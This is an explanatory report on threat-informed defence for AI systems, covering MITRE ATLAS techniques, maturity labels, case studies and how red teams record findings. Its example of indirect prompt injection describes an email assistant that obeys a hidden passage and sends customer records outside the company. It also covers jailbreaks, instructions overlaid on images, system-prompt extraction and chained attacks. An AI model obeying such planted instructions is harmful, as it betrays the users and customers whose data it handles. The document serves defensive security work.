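# Threat-informed defence for AI systems: setting security priorities from red-team findings and ATLAS techniques

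## What threat-informed defence is, and which parts of an AI system it protects

Threat-informed defence is a method for deciding what to protect first, based on evidence of how attackers behave. Security teams have to prioritise because they nearly always know of more weaknesses in their systems than they have the money or people to fix. The method was first developed to protect ordinary corporate networks. Since 2020 security researchers have been extending it to AI systems, where a successful attack can consist of a few sentences in an email.

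Much of the vocabulary comes from MITRE, an American research organisation that runs federally funded research centres, and from its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded non-profit. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* defines the practice as the "systematic application of a deep understanding of adversary tradecraft and technology to improve defenses". That is broad enough to cover almost anything a competent security team does. The more useful part is the link to risk, which the Center treats in the usual way as a product:

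risk = probability × impact

An organisation can often estimate the impact of an attack from what it knows of its own business, for instance what the theft of its customer list would cost. Probability is harder to estimate, and a team without evidence has to guess it. Threat-informed defence tries to replace that guess with observations of which industries and regions real attackers target and what methods they use.

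### Three activities in a loop

In 2024 the Center published a model called *Measure, Maximize, and Mature Threat-Informed Defense (M3TID)*, because organisations had no definitive guidance on building such a programme. It divides the work into threat intelligence, defensive measures, and test and evaluation.

Threat intelligence means finding out which attackers are likely to target the organisation, what they want and how they try to get it. It should produce a threat model, a tailored account of the attacker behaviours that matter most. Defensive measures are what the organisation does about those behaviours. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Three Dimensions of Threat-Informed Defense* counts staff training, stronger policies, the order of patching and the use of decoys as defensive measures, alongside detection rules. Test and evaluation means attacking the organisation's own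 systems as a known adversary would, to learn whether the measures work. The results guide the next round of the other two activities.

The loop is easy to break because an organisation can study attackers, run defences and hold exercises while passing almost nothing between these activities. The Center's *Measure Threat Informed Defense* describes a fictitious Company A that has met its industry's compliance standard, collects reports on attackers, runs imported detection rules and holds a security exercise once a year. Yet the company does not use the reports to choose its defences, and the exercise does not imitate any particular adversary.

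INFORM, a scored questionnaire, succeeded M3TID in January 2026. *From Insight to Impact* (Cunningham and Valenzuela, 2026) explains why the Center changed the scoring. M3TID weighted every component and level evenly within an activity, although tracking attackers' behaviour is worth much more than tracking the internet addresses they recently used. INFORM gives more points to the practices that matter more. Its overall score is a weighted sum of the scores for threat intelligence (35%), defensive measures (40%) and testing (25%).

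Those percentages come from what the Center calls the "best engineering judgment" of its project team, and it invites organisations to change them. In the model's *Conclusion*, the Center describes the whole model as a hypothesis to be revised as evidence comes in. INFORM grades the security programme, not the threats, so a high score means that knowledge of attackers reaches decision-makers but does not show which weakness to fix next.

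Two more familiar ways to set security priorities are working through a compliance list and sorting flaws by severity. A compliance list requires much the same safeguards whoever is attacking, and a severity rating scores each flaw by itself, whether or not anyone exploits it. Threat-informed defence puts first the weaknesses that relevant attackers are using or will probably use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System applies this approach to software patches by estimating the probability that someone will exploit each vulnerability.

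That scoring system is an example from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Getting Started with Threat-Informed Defense*, which also states that compliance work comes first. An organisation needs a working baseline of ordinary security before knowledge of attackers can do much to improve it.

Threat-informed defence concentrates on attackers' behaviour because behaviour is hard to change. David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain", a diagram the Center relies on heavily, ranks what defenders can know about an attacker by how much trouble the attacker would have changing it. Internet addresses and file signatures are near the bottom because an attacker can replace them easily, and methods of operation are at the top. In an attack on an AI system, the nearest equivalent of an internet address is probably the exact wording of a hostile prompt. When a filter blocks one phrasing, the attacker can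 try another within seconds. Planting instructions where the system will read them is a method, so a defence against it should last longer than a list of forbidden phrases.

### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

MITRE was promoting "threat-based defense" by July 2012, when *A New Cyber Defense Playbook* urged defenders to study past intrusions as a sports team studies film of its opponents. A year later, MITRE began ATT&CK, which is now its public catalogue of how attackers behave in conventional computer networks. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK started as a tool for a research project on detecting intruders already inside Windows networks. The researchers needed a common language for the people playing the attackers and the people trying to catch them.

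In MITRE's terms, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as extracting the credentials a computer keeps in memory. MITRE compiles the techniques mainly from public reports of real incidents.

In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a counterpart to ATT&CK for machine learning. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports a survey that informed it, in which 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The partners copied ATT&CK's structure so that security analysts would not have to learn a new one, and filled it with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had judged effective against systems in production. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed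 machine-learning research at MITRE, defended that restriction in an interview with MITRE, saying that analysts who try to imagine every possible weakness will "never get anywhere".

The matrix got its present name, ATLAS, with its second version in 2021. *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* (Eidson) dates that version to the spring. When the public website opened that June, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique) and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, which suggests that attackers of AI systems had mostly the same goals as attackers of other systems but could use new methods to achieve them.

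ATLAS differs from ATT&CK in the evidence it accepts. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as based on both observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams, which are groups of people, or programs, that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The Center's rewrite of *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* for INFORM gives a stricter account of threat-informed defence, in which the evidence is "what has happened rather than what could happen". Red-team results fit awkwardly with this account because they show what could happen.

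The looser standard seems reasonable for a young technology, since a team that waited for a public record of victims would leave known vulnerabilities open. Some attacks have caused real losses. MITRE cites one that cost more than $77 million, against a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. Because the list mixes observed crimes with demonstrations, ATLAS now gives each technique a maturity label to distinguish them.

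The Center launched the Secure AI project on June 11, 2024, to expand ATLAS. *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (Sundar, 2024) lists four aims: to share incident reports, to write new case studies (including some on generative AI), to describe defences based on documented incidents, and to keep ATLAS aligned with ATT&CK. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, May 2025) describes a second phase, which added structured playbooks for red teams.

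*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the project had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 defences and more than 20 case studies. That is roughly as many techniques and sub-techniques as the whole 2021 list contained. ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, so a team's ranking based on last year's edition may lack techniques that matter to the team now.

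A team also cannot rely on ATLAS alone. By 2020, Microsoft had noticed that attackers of machine-learning systems combined specialised methods with ordinary ones such as phishing. ATT&CK, the conventional catalogue, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in version 20 in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

### One assistant, three layers

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email and can query the customer database. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Its parts include a language model, the software around the model, the database, a set of user accounts and the servers they run on. *Advancing MITRE ATLAS Through Collaborative R&D*, from AttackIQ, a security company that takes part in the Center's work, similarly describes the scope of ATLAS as models, data, supporting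 infrastructure, supply chain and deployment pipelines. A coarser division, based roughly on who can change each part, is easier to use for setting a budget.

The model layer is the trained model itself. Its weakness in this example is that it may treat text it reads as instructions. An outsider sends an employee an email with a hidden passage that tells the assistant to look up customer records and send them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant reads the passage and may obey it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in content that an AI system reads rather than typing them in as a user.

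The distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection has entered official terminology. The OECD's summary of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the American standards agency, lists the two separately. NIST is revising the taxonomy, and the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

Only someone who can retrain the model can change how it responds to the hidden passage. If the company rents the model, that is usually the developer. The company can complain to the developer, switch to another model, or build protections around the model, but those protections belong to the next layer.

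The application layer consists of the software, data and tools connected to the model. Suppose the assistant queries the database through a single account that can read every customer's record, whoever is asking. The company's own developers can fix this by limiting each query to the records that the employee asking is entitled to see. The model is still just as vulnerable to injection, but a successful attack might now reach a few dozen records instead of all of them.

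The infrastructure layer sits beneath both and consists of machines, networks, identities and the supply chain of outside components. Attackers have exploited this layer through Ray, a program that distributes computing jobs across many machines and that organisations use to run AI workloads. One of Ray's interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had authority to submit them. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, report that unknown attackers used this gap for seven months to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. They put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

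If the company's assistant ran on such a cluster, its infrastructure staff could close the gap by restricting who can reach the interface over the network, and Ray's developers could add the missing check. Better model training would not help. In this case, which ATLAS calls ShadowRay, security scans did not include the gap because of a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or an intended feature. A team that ranked scan results by severity would therefore have missed it, even after reports of attacks gave good reason to act.

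In ATLAS, a mitigation is a general description of a defence. Colter and colleagues explain that mitigations cover "security concepts and classes of technologies" that can prevent a technique from succeeding. One example is guardrails, which limit what a generative model may output. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation has installed or could install, such as a filter that checks this assistant's outgoing messages for customer data. Organisations budget for controls because a control, unlike a mitigation, has a price, an owner and a measurable failure rate.

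### From evidence to budget

The steps have to be done in order because each one needs the result of the one before it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Maximize & Mature Threat-Informed Defense* makes the same point about security programmes in general, noting that a team cannot tailor its tests or detection rules to a threat until it has a threat model.

For an AI system, the team starts by reading ATLAS for techniques that could work against a system like its own. A red team then tries those techniques on the actual system and records each result as a finding, with the test conditions, the success rate and the consequence. The team ranks the techniques using both ATLAS and the findings. In the example, indirect prompt injection through email would probably rank near the top, because any outsider can send an email and the customer database is within reach. The team then looks for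 controls that would stop or limit the highest-ranked techniques, and checks which of those controls it already has.

It divides the budget only after that. The Center recommends treating this decision as a portfolio, because the benefits of controls overlap. It gives the example of tools that watch individual computers for signs of intrusion. One such tool may improve the defence, but a second, similar one will not double the benefit. The same reasoning applies to controls in different layers. Once the developers have narrowed the assistant's access to the database, a better-trained model is still useful, but it has fewer records to protect.

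## What ATLAS records, and how strong its evidence is

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and a publicly downloadable data file. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the file contains tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. Most people know ATLAS as a matrix of technique names arranged under tactics. The underlying records are more useful for setting priorities because they show what evidence MITRE has that a technique works and whether a real attacker has used it.

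### One technique, field by field

The email attack on the company's assistant belongs under LLM Prompt Injection (an LLM is a large language model), which has the identifier AML.T0051 in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for July 2026. Red teams should record the identifier with each finding because MITRE changes the names. In September 2025, for example, it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. MITRE also changes some identifiers. Publish Poisoned Datasets was a separate technique in May 2026, according to AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a third-party summary of that month's file. By July, MITRE had moved it under a broader technique and given it a new number, so red teams should record the ATLAS release beside the identifier.

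ATLAS defines prompt injection as malicious input that makes a language model act in unintended ways. It presents injection as a possible route to initial access, the tactic in which an attacker first gets into the system. The same injection may also get past the model's defences or issue privileged commands, goals that usually come later, so one technique can appear at several points in one attack.

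MITRE divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques: Direct, Indirect and Triggered. The Triggered form applies only to agents, and its prompt stays inactive until a user's action or some other event activates it. The company's assistant is exposed to the Indirect form when an employee asks for a summary of the morning's email. If the company later lets the assistant process each email on arrival, the attacker no longer has to wait for an employee's request, and the Triggered form applies too.

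The "platforms" field lists the kinds of system a technique affects. The four values in use are Generative AI, Agentic AI, Predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and Enterprise (conventional computing). Prompt injection has the first two. A company can use this field to shorten its list of techniques quickly. For example, if its chatbot has no tools, it can set aside AI Agent Tool Invocation, which MITRE assigns only to Agentic AI. Some entries, such as Phishing, also cross-reference ATT&CK, but prompt injection does not.

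ATLAS records mitigations separately and links them to the techniques they might prevent. Besides guardrails, Colter and colleagues describe two additions from 2024 that bear on prompt injection. The first, model alignment, is further training to bring the model's behaviour into line with safety and security policies. The second, guidelines, consists of safety controls placed between the user's input and the model. That wording suits direct injection better than the email attack, where the hostile text does not come from the user. A team should therefore read a mitigation's definition before assuming that it covers every sub-technique.

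The last field is maturity, MITRE's label for the evidence behind a technique. MITRE labels both prompt injection as a whole and its Direct form Realized, the highest level, but labels the Indirect and Triggered forms only Demonstrated. A manager who reads only the overall label would conclude that MITRE has evidence of criminals carrying out the email attack, when the evidence for that sub-technique is a demonstration.

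The label is also hard to check from the entry, because its reference list is empty and readers have to find the evidence in the case studies. The entry's modification date is May 27, 2026, but most of the older entries have the same date, which suggests a bulk edit rather than a new review of the evidence for each one.

### How an attack becomes a case study

A case study retells one attack as a series of steps and assigns a technique to each step. The ShadowRay attacks on computing clusters are a simple example. An analyst first puts the attackers' actions in order. The attackers reached an interface that did not check who was sending jobs, ran their own jobs, took sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency.

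The analyst then matches the actions to techniques. Under the definitions in the July 2026 file, the break-in fits Exploit Public-Facing Application, the theft of information fits Exfiltration via Cyber Means, and the theft of computing time fits Financial Harm. The first two techniques belong only to the Enterprise platform. Although the victims were running AI workloads, conventional security staff would have recognised most of the attack.

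If no technique fits an action, MITRE can add one. Colter and colleagues list four techniques that came out of their work on the 2024 case studies. One is Publish Hallucinated Entities, in which an attacker registers a software package or web address that a language model has invented, and waits for someone to follow the model's advice. The steps of a completed case study also become evidence for the techniques, and technique pages have shown examples taken from those steps since October 2021 (MITRE, 2021). A single well-documented attack can supply an example for every technique in its chain, including trivial ones, so several techniques may all rest on one event.

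Outsiders can propose case studies, and the September 2025 release included one from a user. The website checks uploaded files against a schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields. This check catches missing fields but cannot establish that the attack took place, so the quality of a case study depends on its source and reviewers.

Colter and colleagues say that the case studies come from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". The real-world attacks, or incidents, are carried out against victims who have not agreed to them. In an exercise, researchers or a red team attack a system with its owner's permission, or attack their own copy, and usually stop before doing harm. An incident shows that someone had the ability and a reason to use a technique, while an exercise shows only that the technique can work. But exercises often give defenders better technical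 detail. A red team can document every attempt, including failed ones, whereas the ShadowRay attackers are still unknown.

Some cases are hard to classify as either attacks or research. Verizon contributed the example of an X user called Pliny the Prompter, who repeatedly posts jailbreaks of the latest models. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its developer meant it to withhold. Pliny also publishes a collection of methods for others to use. Colter and colleagues call him an attacker, but he could as easily be considered a researcher who doesn't follow the usual disclosure practices.

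### How large the catalogue is, and what has been growing

Published counts of ATLAS's contents go out of date quickly, and some are hard to match to a release. Akto, which sells guardrails for AI agents, gives figures for version 5.1.0 of November 2025. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same figures for version 5.4.0, so one of the two vendors has probably attached them to the wrong release. Akto is more likely to be right, judging by how the case studies are numbered. Zenity, which secures AI agents, says that the first update of 2026 included case study AML.CS0042. If the case studies are numbered from zero, as the techniques are, 42 came before it, which matches Akto's total for November.

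The latest full set of counts comes from a secondary source, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) by EC-Council, which certifies security professionals. Its figure of 170 techniques probably includes sub-techniques, since AICSR's summary of the May file gives 101 techniques.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 15 | MITRE |
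| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | about 84 | about 56 | 32 | 42 | Akto |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | not given | not given | not given | AICSR |
| August 2026 (release not named) | 16 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | see left | 35 | 57 | EC-Council |

On that reading, the number of techniques and sub-techniques grew by about half in eleven months, from 112 to 170. The number of case studies grew by 73% and the number of mitigations by 35%.

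Much of the change concerns agents. In version 5.0.0, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques that it developed with Zenity. They cover ways to plant lasting instructions in an agent's memory, change its configuration, find the passwords it can reach, and use its tools to send data out. In October 2025, MITRE added a tactic, Lateral Movement, for attackers who move from one part of an AI environment to another. In the tactic's description, MITRE warns that agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

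In 2026, Zenity contributed to AI Service API, a technique in which attackers use an organisation's existing AI services to stay hidden. In January, MITRE added a technique covering poisoned agent tools, and in March one in which attackers waste a victim's money by making an agent perform expensive, pointless tasks. MITRE now releases updates monthly, so it can add a technique soon after someone reports it. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project has also produced its first Rapid Response Report, a faster format for analysing new incidents. Sundar's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) covers MITRE's February investigation of the OpenClaw agent.

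ATLAS grows when someone has the time and money to write entries, so this growth does not measure how much attackers are doing. Zenity, which sells agent security and presumably knows the subject well, helped write the entries on agents. A part of ATLAS with few entries may be one that no contributor has worked on yet.

### What the three maturity levels mean

MITRE added the maturity field in version 5.0.0. The release notes define three levels:

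- Feasible: researchers have shown the technique "to work in a research or academic setting".
- Demonstrated: the technique has proved "effective in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system".
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique "in a real-world incident" against an AI-enabled system.

The levels reflect both the type of target and the type of attacker. Moving from Feasible to Demonstrated changes the target from a laboratory set-up to something like a working product, while Demonstrated and Realized differ in who carries out the attack. A higher level does not mean that a technique is more reliable or more harmful.

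In the July 2026 file, the 77 techniques numbered from AML.T0000 to AML.T0090 make up roughly the older three quarters of the catalogue. Of these, 37 are Realized, 36 Demonstrated and 4 Feasible. Their 66 sub-techniques have weaker evidence, with 20 Realized, 35 Demonstrated and 11 Feasible. Newer techniques may have a different mix.

The Realized group includes a lot of conventional crime. Of the 77 techniques, 23 belong only to the Enterprise platform, and 15 of those (65%) are Realized, including phishing, the use of stolen accounts and the exploitation of public websites. Of the other 54, which affect some kind of AI system directly, 22 (41%) are Realized. Of the 15 agent entries added in September 2025, only Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is now Realized, and the other 14 are Demonstrated.

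Researchers have put great effort into calculating small changes to an image or other input that make a model misclassify it. MITRE lists three forms of this, which differ in how much access the attacker has to the model, and labels all three Demonstrated. It labels changing the input by hand, through trial and error, as Realized, so the attackers in the record seem to have succeeded without these calculations.

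Some labels are hard to defend. MITRE rates searching pre-print servers for a victim's research as Demonstrated but searching journals and conference proceedings as only Feasible, although an attacker can obviously read a journal. Presumably a documented attack included the first but not the second. ATLAS also has two entries for learning a model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it, and labels one Feasible and the other Demonstrated.

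In two cases the label looks too low given evidence that MITRE or its partners have published. Membership inference, which tests whether a given item was in a model's training data, is labelled Feasible. Colter and colleagues describe researchers who recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in query costs, then used membership inference to separate memorised text from text the model had invented. ChatGPT is surely a realistic system. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is also labelled Feasible, although its own entry cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The fraud may not count as Realized because the definition requires an attack on an AI-enabled system, and the fraudsters deceived people.

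It is safest to treat a label as the minimum evidence that exists for a technique. A Realized label is good reason to believe that an attack of that kind has happened. Such an attack may also have happened when the label is Feasible, because that label is only weak evidence that none has.

### Why a label cannot measure frequency

Cunningham and Dotter say that the website's new maturity filter lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". The filter helps readers find techniques with known victims, but using it alone to set priorities could leave serious threats unaddressed. If the company in the example filtered ATLAS for Realized entries, it would see the general prompt injection technique but not the Indirect sub-technique, which reaches its customer database through an email.

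The filter cannot be used as a measure of probability because a label does not show how many incidents have occurred. One public incident is enough to make a technique Realized, and further incidents do not change the label. ATLAS also does not record how many systems were exposed or how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate a rate from the incidents.

A little arithmetic shows how far the label can drift from actual use. Suppose attackers use a technique N times, and each attack has the same independent chance q of becoming public. The chance that at least one becomes public is

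P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Let q be 5%, a number chosen only for illustration. After 10 attacks P is about 40%, so the technique probably still has no public incident and remains Demonstrated. After 100 attacks P is over 99%. If the victims of a second technique always go public, one attack makes it Realized. After 10 attacks with the first technique and one with the second, a team that ranked them by label would probably put the second higher, even though attackers had used it less.

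The real values of q are unknown, but they must vary a great deal between techniques. MITRE notes that attackers can test an attack offline on a copy of the model, where the victim has almost no chance of seeing it. Building a substitute model to practise on is just as hard to see. Both techniques are Demonstrated, and they might stay that way however often criminals use them. Using a stolen account to run up charges for AI services is much easier to notice, because the owner gets the bill.

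### Who reports, and who stays silent

Researchers have good reason to publish new attacks, which bring them a conference paper or attention for their security company, and the most convincing way to present an attack is to demonstrate it on a well-known system. Victims gain little from publicity and risk embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Many may also not know they have anything to report, because an assistant that obeys a hidden instruction can leave logs that look like ordinary use.

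These incentives bias ATLAS towards attacks that are new and easy to demonstrate. They probably also explain part of the gap between AI techniques and conventional ones. Organisations have had decades to learn to detect stolen passwords, and far less time to learn what a poisoned agent looks like. Attackers may also prefer ordinary methods because those still work. The labels can't be used to distinguish poor detection from attackers' preferences, but the difference affects how to spend a security budget. If the gap mostly reflects poor detection, attacks on models and agents are more common than the record suggests, but if it reflects attackers' preferences, spending on conventional security will achieve more.

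The incidents that MITRE cites from 2025 and 2026 give some support to the second explanation. In one, attackers stole users' private data through a poisoned tool server, a program that gives agents extra abilities. In another, an attacker compromised Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. MITRE also describes criminals taking over customers' accounts with AI services and selling access to them. In all of these, the attacker got in through software that people chose to install or through somebody's account. Security teams were dealing with both problems long before language models, although an agent's permissions can make the consequences worse.

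Many of the reports behind these entries come from companies that sell AI services or security products, so even the Realized entries depend on what a company saw and decided to publish. These entries may overrepresent attacks that the companies' products can detect.

Demonstrations are still useful as warnings. Colter and colleagues described in 2024 how researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that secures AI models, had hidden ransomware inside ResNet18, an openly available image-recognition model. The July 2026 ATLAS file labels embedding malware in a model as Realized. A company that downloads models from public sites would have had good reason to take the HiddenLayer result seriously. One such case does not show how often criminals go on to use demonstrated techniques, and ATLAS does not publish the history of label changes needed to work that out.

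### MITRE's answer to the silence

MITRE responded to the problem of unreported attacks with the AI Incident Sharing initiative, whose website opened in September 2024. Members of a trusted group submit details of attacks on AI systems in operation and receive anonymised data from other members' submissions. Colter and colleagues list the information that would help defenders: which parts of the AI system were affected, who was using it, what is known about the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack. The reports build on STIX 2.1, a standard for exchanging information about cyber threats, so members can feed them into tools they already have.

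Colter and colleagues compare the scheme with two others that MITRE operates: CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and ASIAS, which collects safety data from the aviation industry. ASIAS is the closer comparison. Airlines share information about dangerous events because a near miss at one airline may be a crash at another, and they do so on the understanding that the data will not embarrass them. A company whose AI assistant has leaked customer records needs similar assurance before it shares what happened.

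Anonymity prevents outside readers from checking a report, because they don't know whose system it concerns. A small company outside the trusted group does not see the reports, and benefits only if MITRE turns them into public case studies or techniques. The scheme also does not help victims who never noticed the attack.

It is unclear how many incidents the scheme has collected. The 2024 announcement came too early to give results. In their May 2026 review of the wider project, Cunningham and Dotter count new techniques, mitigations and case studies, but they don't report how many incidents were shared or how many of the 20 or more new case studies began as confidential reports. Even with every name removed, a count of incidents by year and type of system would give defenders a first lower bound on how often these techniques are used, though it would miss attacks that nobody noticed.

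## Turning red-team results into findings that can be compared

A company can learn from ATLAS that outsiders have inserted instructions into assistants like its own, but it must test its own assistant to find out whether the technique works there, and how often. Red teams often report the result as an anecdote, perhaps with a screenshot of the alarming behaviour. One anecdote is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a collection of them is very hard to rank because the testers worked under different conditions and stopped at different points.

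Published research has a similar problem. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about which system is safer depend on comparing success rates that measure different things. To avoid the same mistake when ranking its findings, a company needs to record enough about each test.

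### Testing the model or the whole system

In a model test, testers send prompts directly to the trained model and examine the output. In a system test, they attack the model together with the software, accounts and data around it, as an outsider would encounter them.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products. Some products were models offered through a cloud interface, and others were assistants, plugins and applications built on models. The paper gives eight lessons and five case studies, which are good evidence of the kinds of weakness a red team can find. It gives no overall success rates, so it is weak evidence of how common those weaknesses are.

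In one case study, the team tested a model that accepts images and text. It usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the testers overlaid the instructions on an image. That weakness comes from the model's training, so every product that uses the model is vulnerable unless something else blocks the attack.

In another case study, an AI service that processes video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. A malicious video file could make the service access internal resources, a flaw that a test of the model would have missed. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

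System tests can also show how small weaknesses combine. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to find the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

For the company's email assistant, a model test could measure how often the model obeys a hidden instruction, but it would not reveal that the assistant's database account can read every customer's record, which largely determines how bad a successful attack would be. A system test would reveal this, but if the attack fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the instruction or a filter may have happened to recognise the tester's wording. Repeating the test with the filter off distinguishes the two explanations and shows how much the company depends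 on that filter.

Choosing between models also takes less effort with model tests, because testers can give every candidate the same prompts. The choice of prompts still matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand instructions in an encoding such as base64, so testing it for encoded attacks would probably waste effort.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue for much broader system tests in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They divide an AI system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want red teams to challenge decisions at each one, including whether the problem needs AI at all. Their complaint that current practice concentrates too much on models is fair. But a doubt about whether to build the assistant has no attempts or successes to count, so it can't be ranked alongside test results and belongs in a design review.

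### People and programs as attackers

In manual testing, a person writes an attack, reads the response and decides what to try next. In automated testing, language models usually do these tasks. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which one model writes an attack, another judges the target's response, and the first uses that judgement to revise its next attempt. This is cheaper than paying human testers, whose cost limits the number and variety of test cases.

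*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks using 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges in Crucible, a testing environment built by the company Dreadnode. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Successful manual attempts were often faster, by a factor of 5.2 in median cases, and people did better on some challenges that needed creative reasoning. Part of the gap in success rates may reflect the attackers' skill, since skilled people are probably more likely to automate.

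Microsoft's team built its own tool, PyRIT, after it had too many products to test entirely by hand. Automation also lets the team repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to choose targets and design attacks on whole systems. They also use experts to judge answers about subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, where they find language models less reliable.

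Success rates for human and automated attacks may not be comparable, even within one study. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences with both but scored them differently. Human competitors had to make the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's original task, while automated attacks only had to make it complete the attacker's task, which is easier.

### The finding record

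Suppose the company's red team sends its manager this finding:

> The email assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection. We made it leak customer data. Severity: critical.

This may all be true, but the manager can't tell whether the attack worked once in three attempts or once in 3,000. The tester might have been an outsider with an email account or a developer with the filters turned off. The manager also can't tell from the finding what to fix.

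Microsoft's team describes an attack in terms of the system attacked, the attacker, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, which covers what happened but leaves out the counts. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a precise definition of success, a description of the goals the test samples from, and the attacker's constraints and resources. The record below combines the two approaches. The figures in the repaired finding are invented.

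| Field | What to record | Repaired finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | What the attacker can reach and already knows | An outsider who can email one employee and knows the name of the database tool |
| Goal | The intended result and the test for success | Send a customer record outside the company; success means the record reaches a test mailbox |
| ATLAS technique | Identifier and release | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, Indirect form; July 2026 file |
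| Controls switched on | Every safeguard active during the test | Spam filter and outgoing-mail filter |
| Attempts | Number, and what counts as one | 100 emails with different wordings, each in a fresh session |
| Successes | Number that met the test | 12 |
| Effort | Time, money, skill and tools | One experienced tester for two days, without automation |
| Consequence | What the attacker gains, and the most they could gain | One record per success; the account can read all 40,000 |
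| Root cause | The fault that a named team can fix | The database account is not limited to records the employee may see |

The team should also record the date and the versions of the model and the assistant, because a change to either may change the result. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible. They add that a banking chatbot, for example, needs probes about banking. Comparing its success rate with that of an unrelated application would be misleading, even if both tests used 100 prompts.

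The definition of an attempt can hide large differences in effort. In the original comparison in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), one method requested a single answer to each attack prompt, while another ran five searches with up to five rounds of rephrasing in each. A follow-up experiment limited both methods to five candidate responses per goal. Without such a limit, a method can look better simply because it had more chances.

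The test for success can distort the rate too. Researchers often use a language model as the judge, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how its mistakes affect the result:

reported rate = (share of real successes it accepts × true rate) + (share of failures it accepts × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The distortion can be worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.5% and a judge counts 90% of successes and 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 2.4%, nearly five times too high. The company avoids this by checking whether a customer record reached the test mailbox.

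### Merging duplicates and assigning techniques

Testers working in parallel often report one weakness several times. Suppose the company's team extracts customer records three times, using text hidden in an email, a calendar invitation and an attached PDF. Limiting the database account's permissions would reduce the damage from all three attacks, so they belong in one finding that lists the three entry points.

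The company should keep the counts for each route separate. If the email attack worked in 12 of 100 attempts and the PDF attack worked in none of 20, the combined rate of 10% doesn't match the observed rate for either attack.

A root cause can also be too general to be useful. "The model obeys text it reads" would merge almost every injection finding into one record that only the model's developer could close. A root cause is useful if one fix, by a team the company can name, would stop or limit every attack in the record. Some records will need two causes. In Microsoft's scheme, an attack may exploit several weaknesses, and fixing one weakness may take more than one mitigation.

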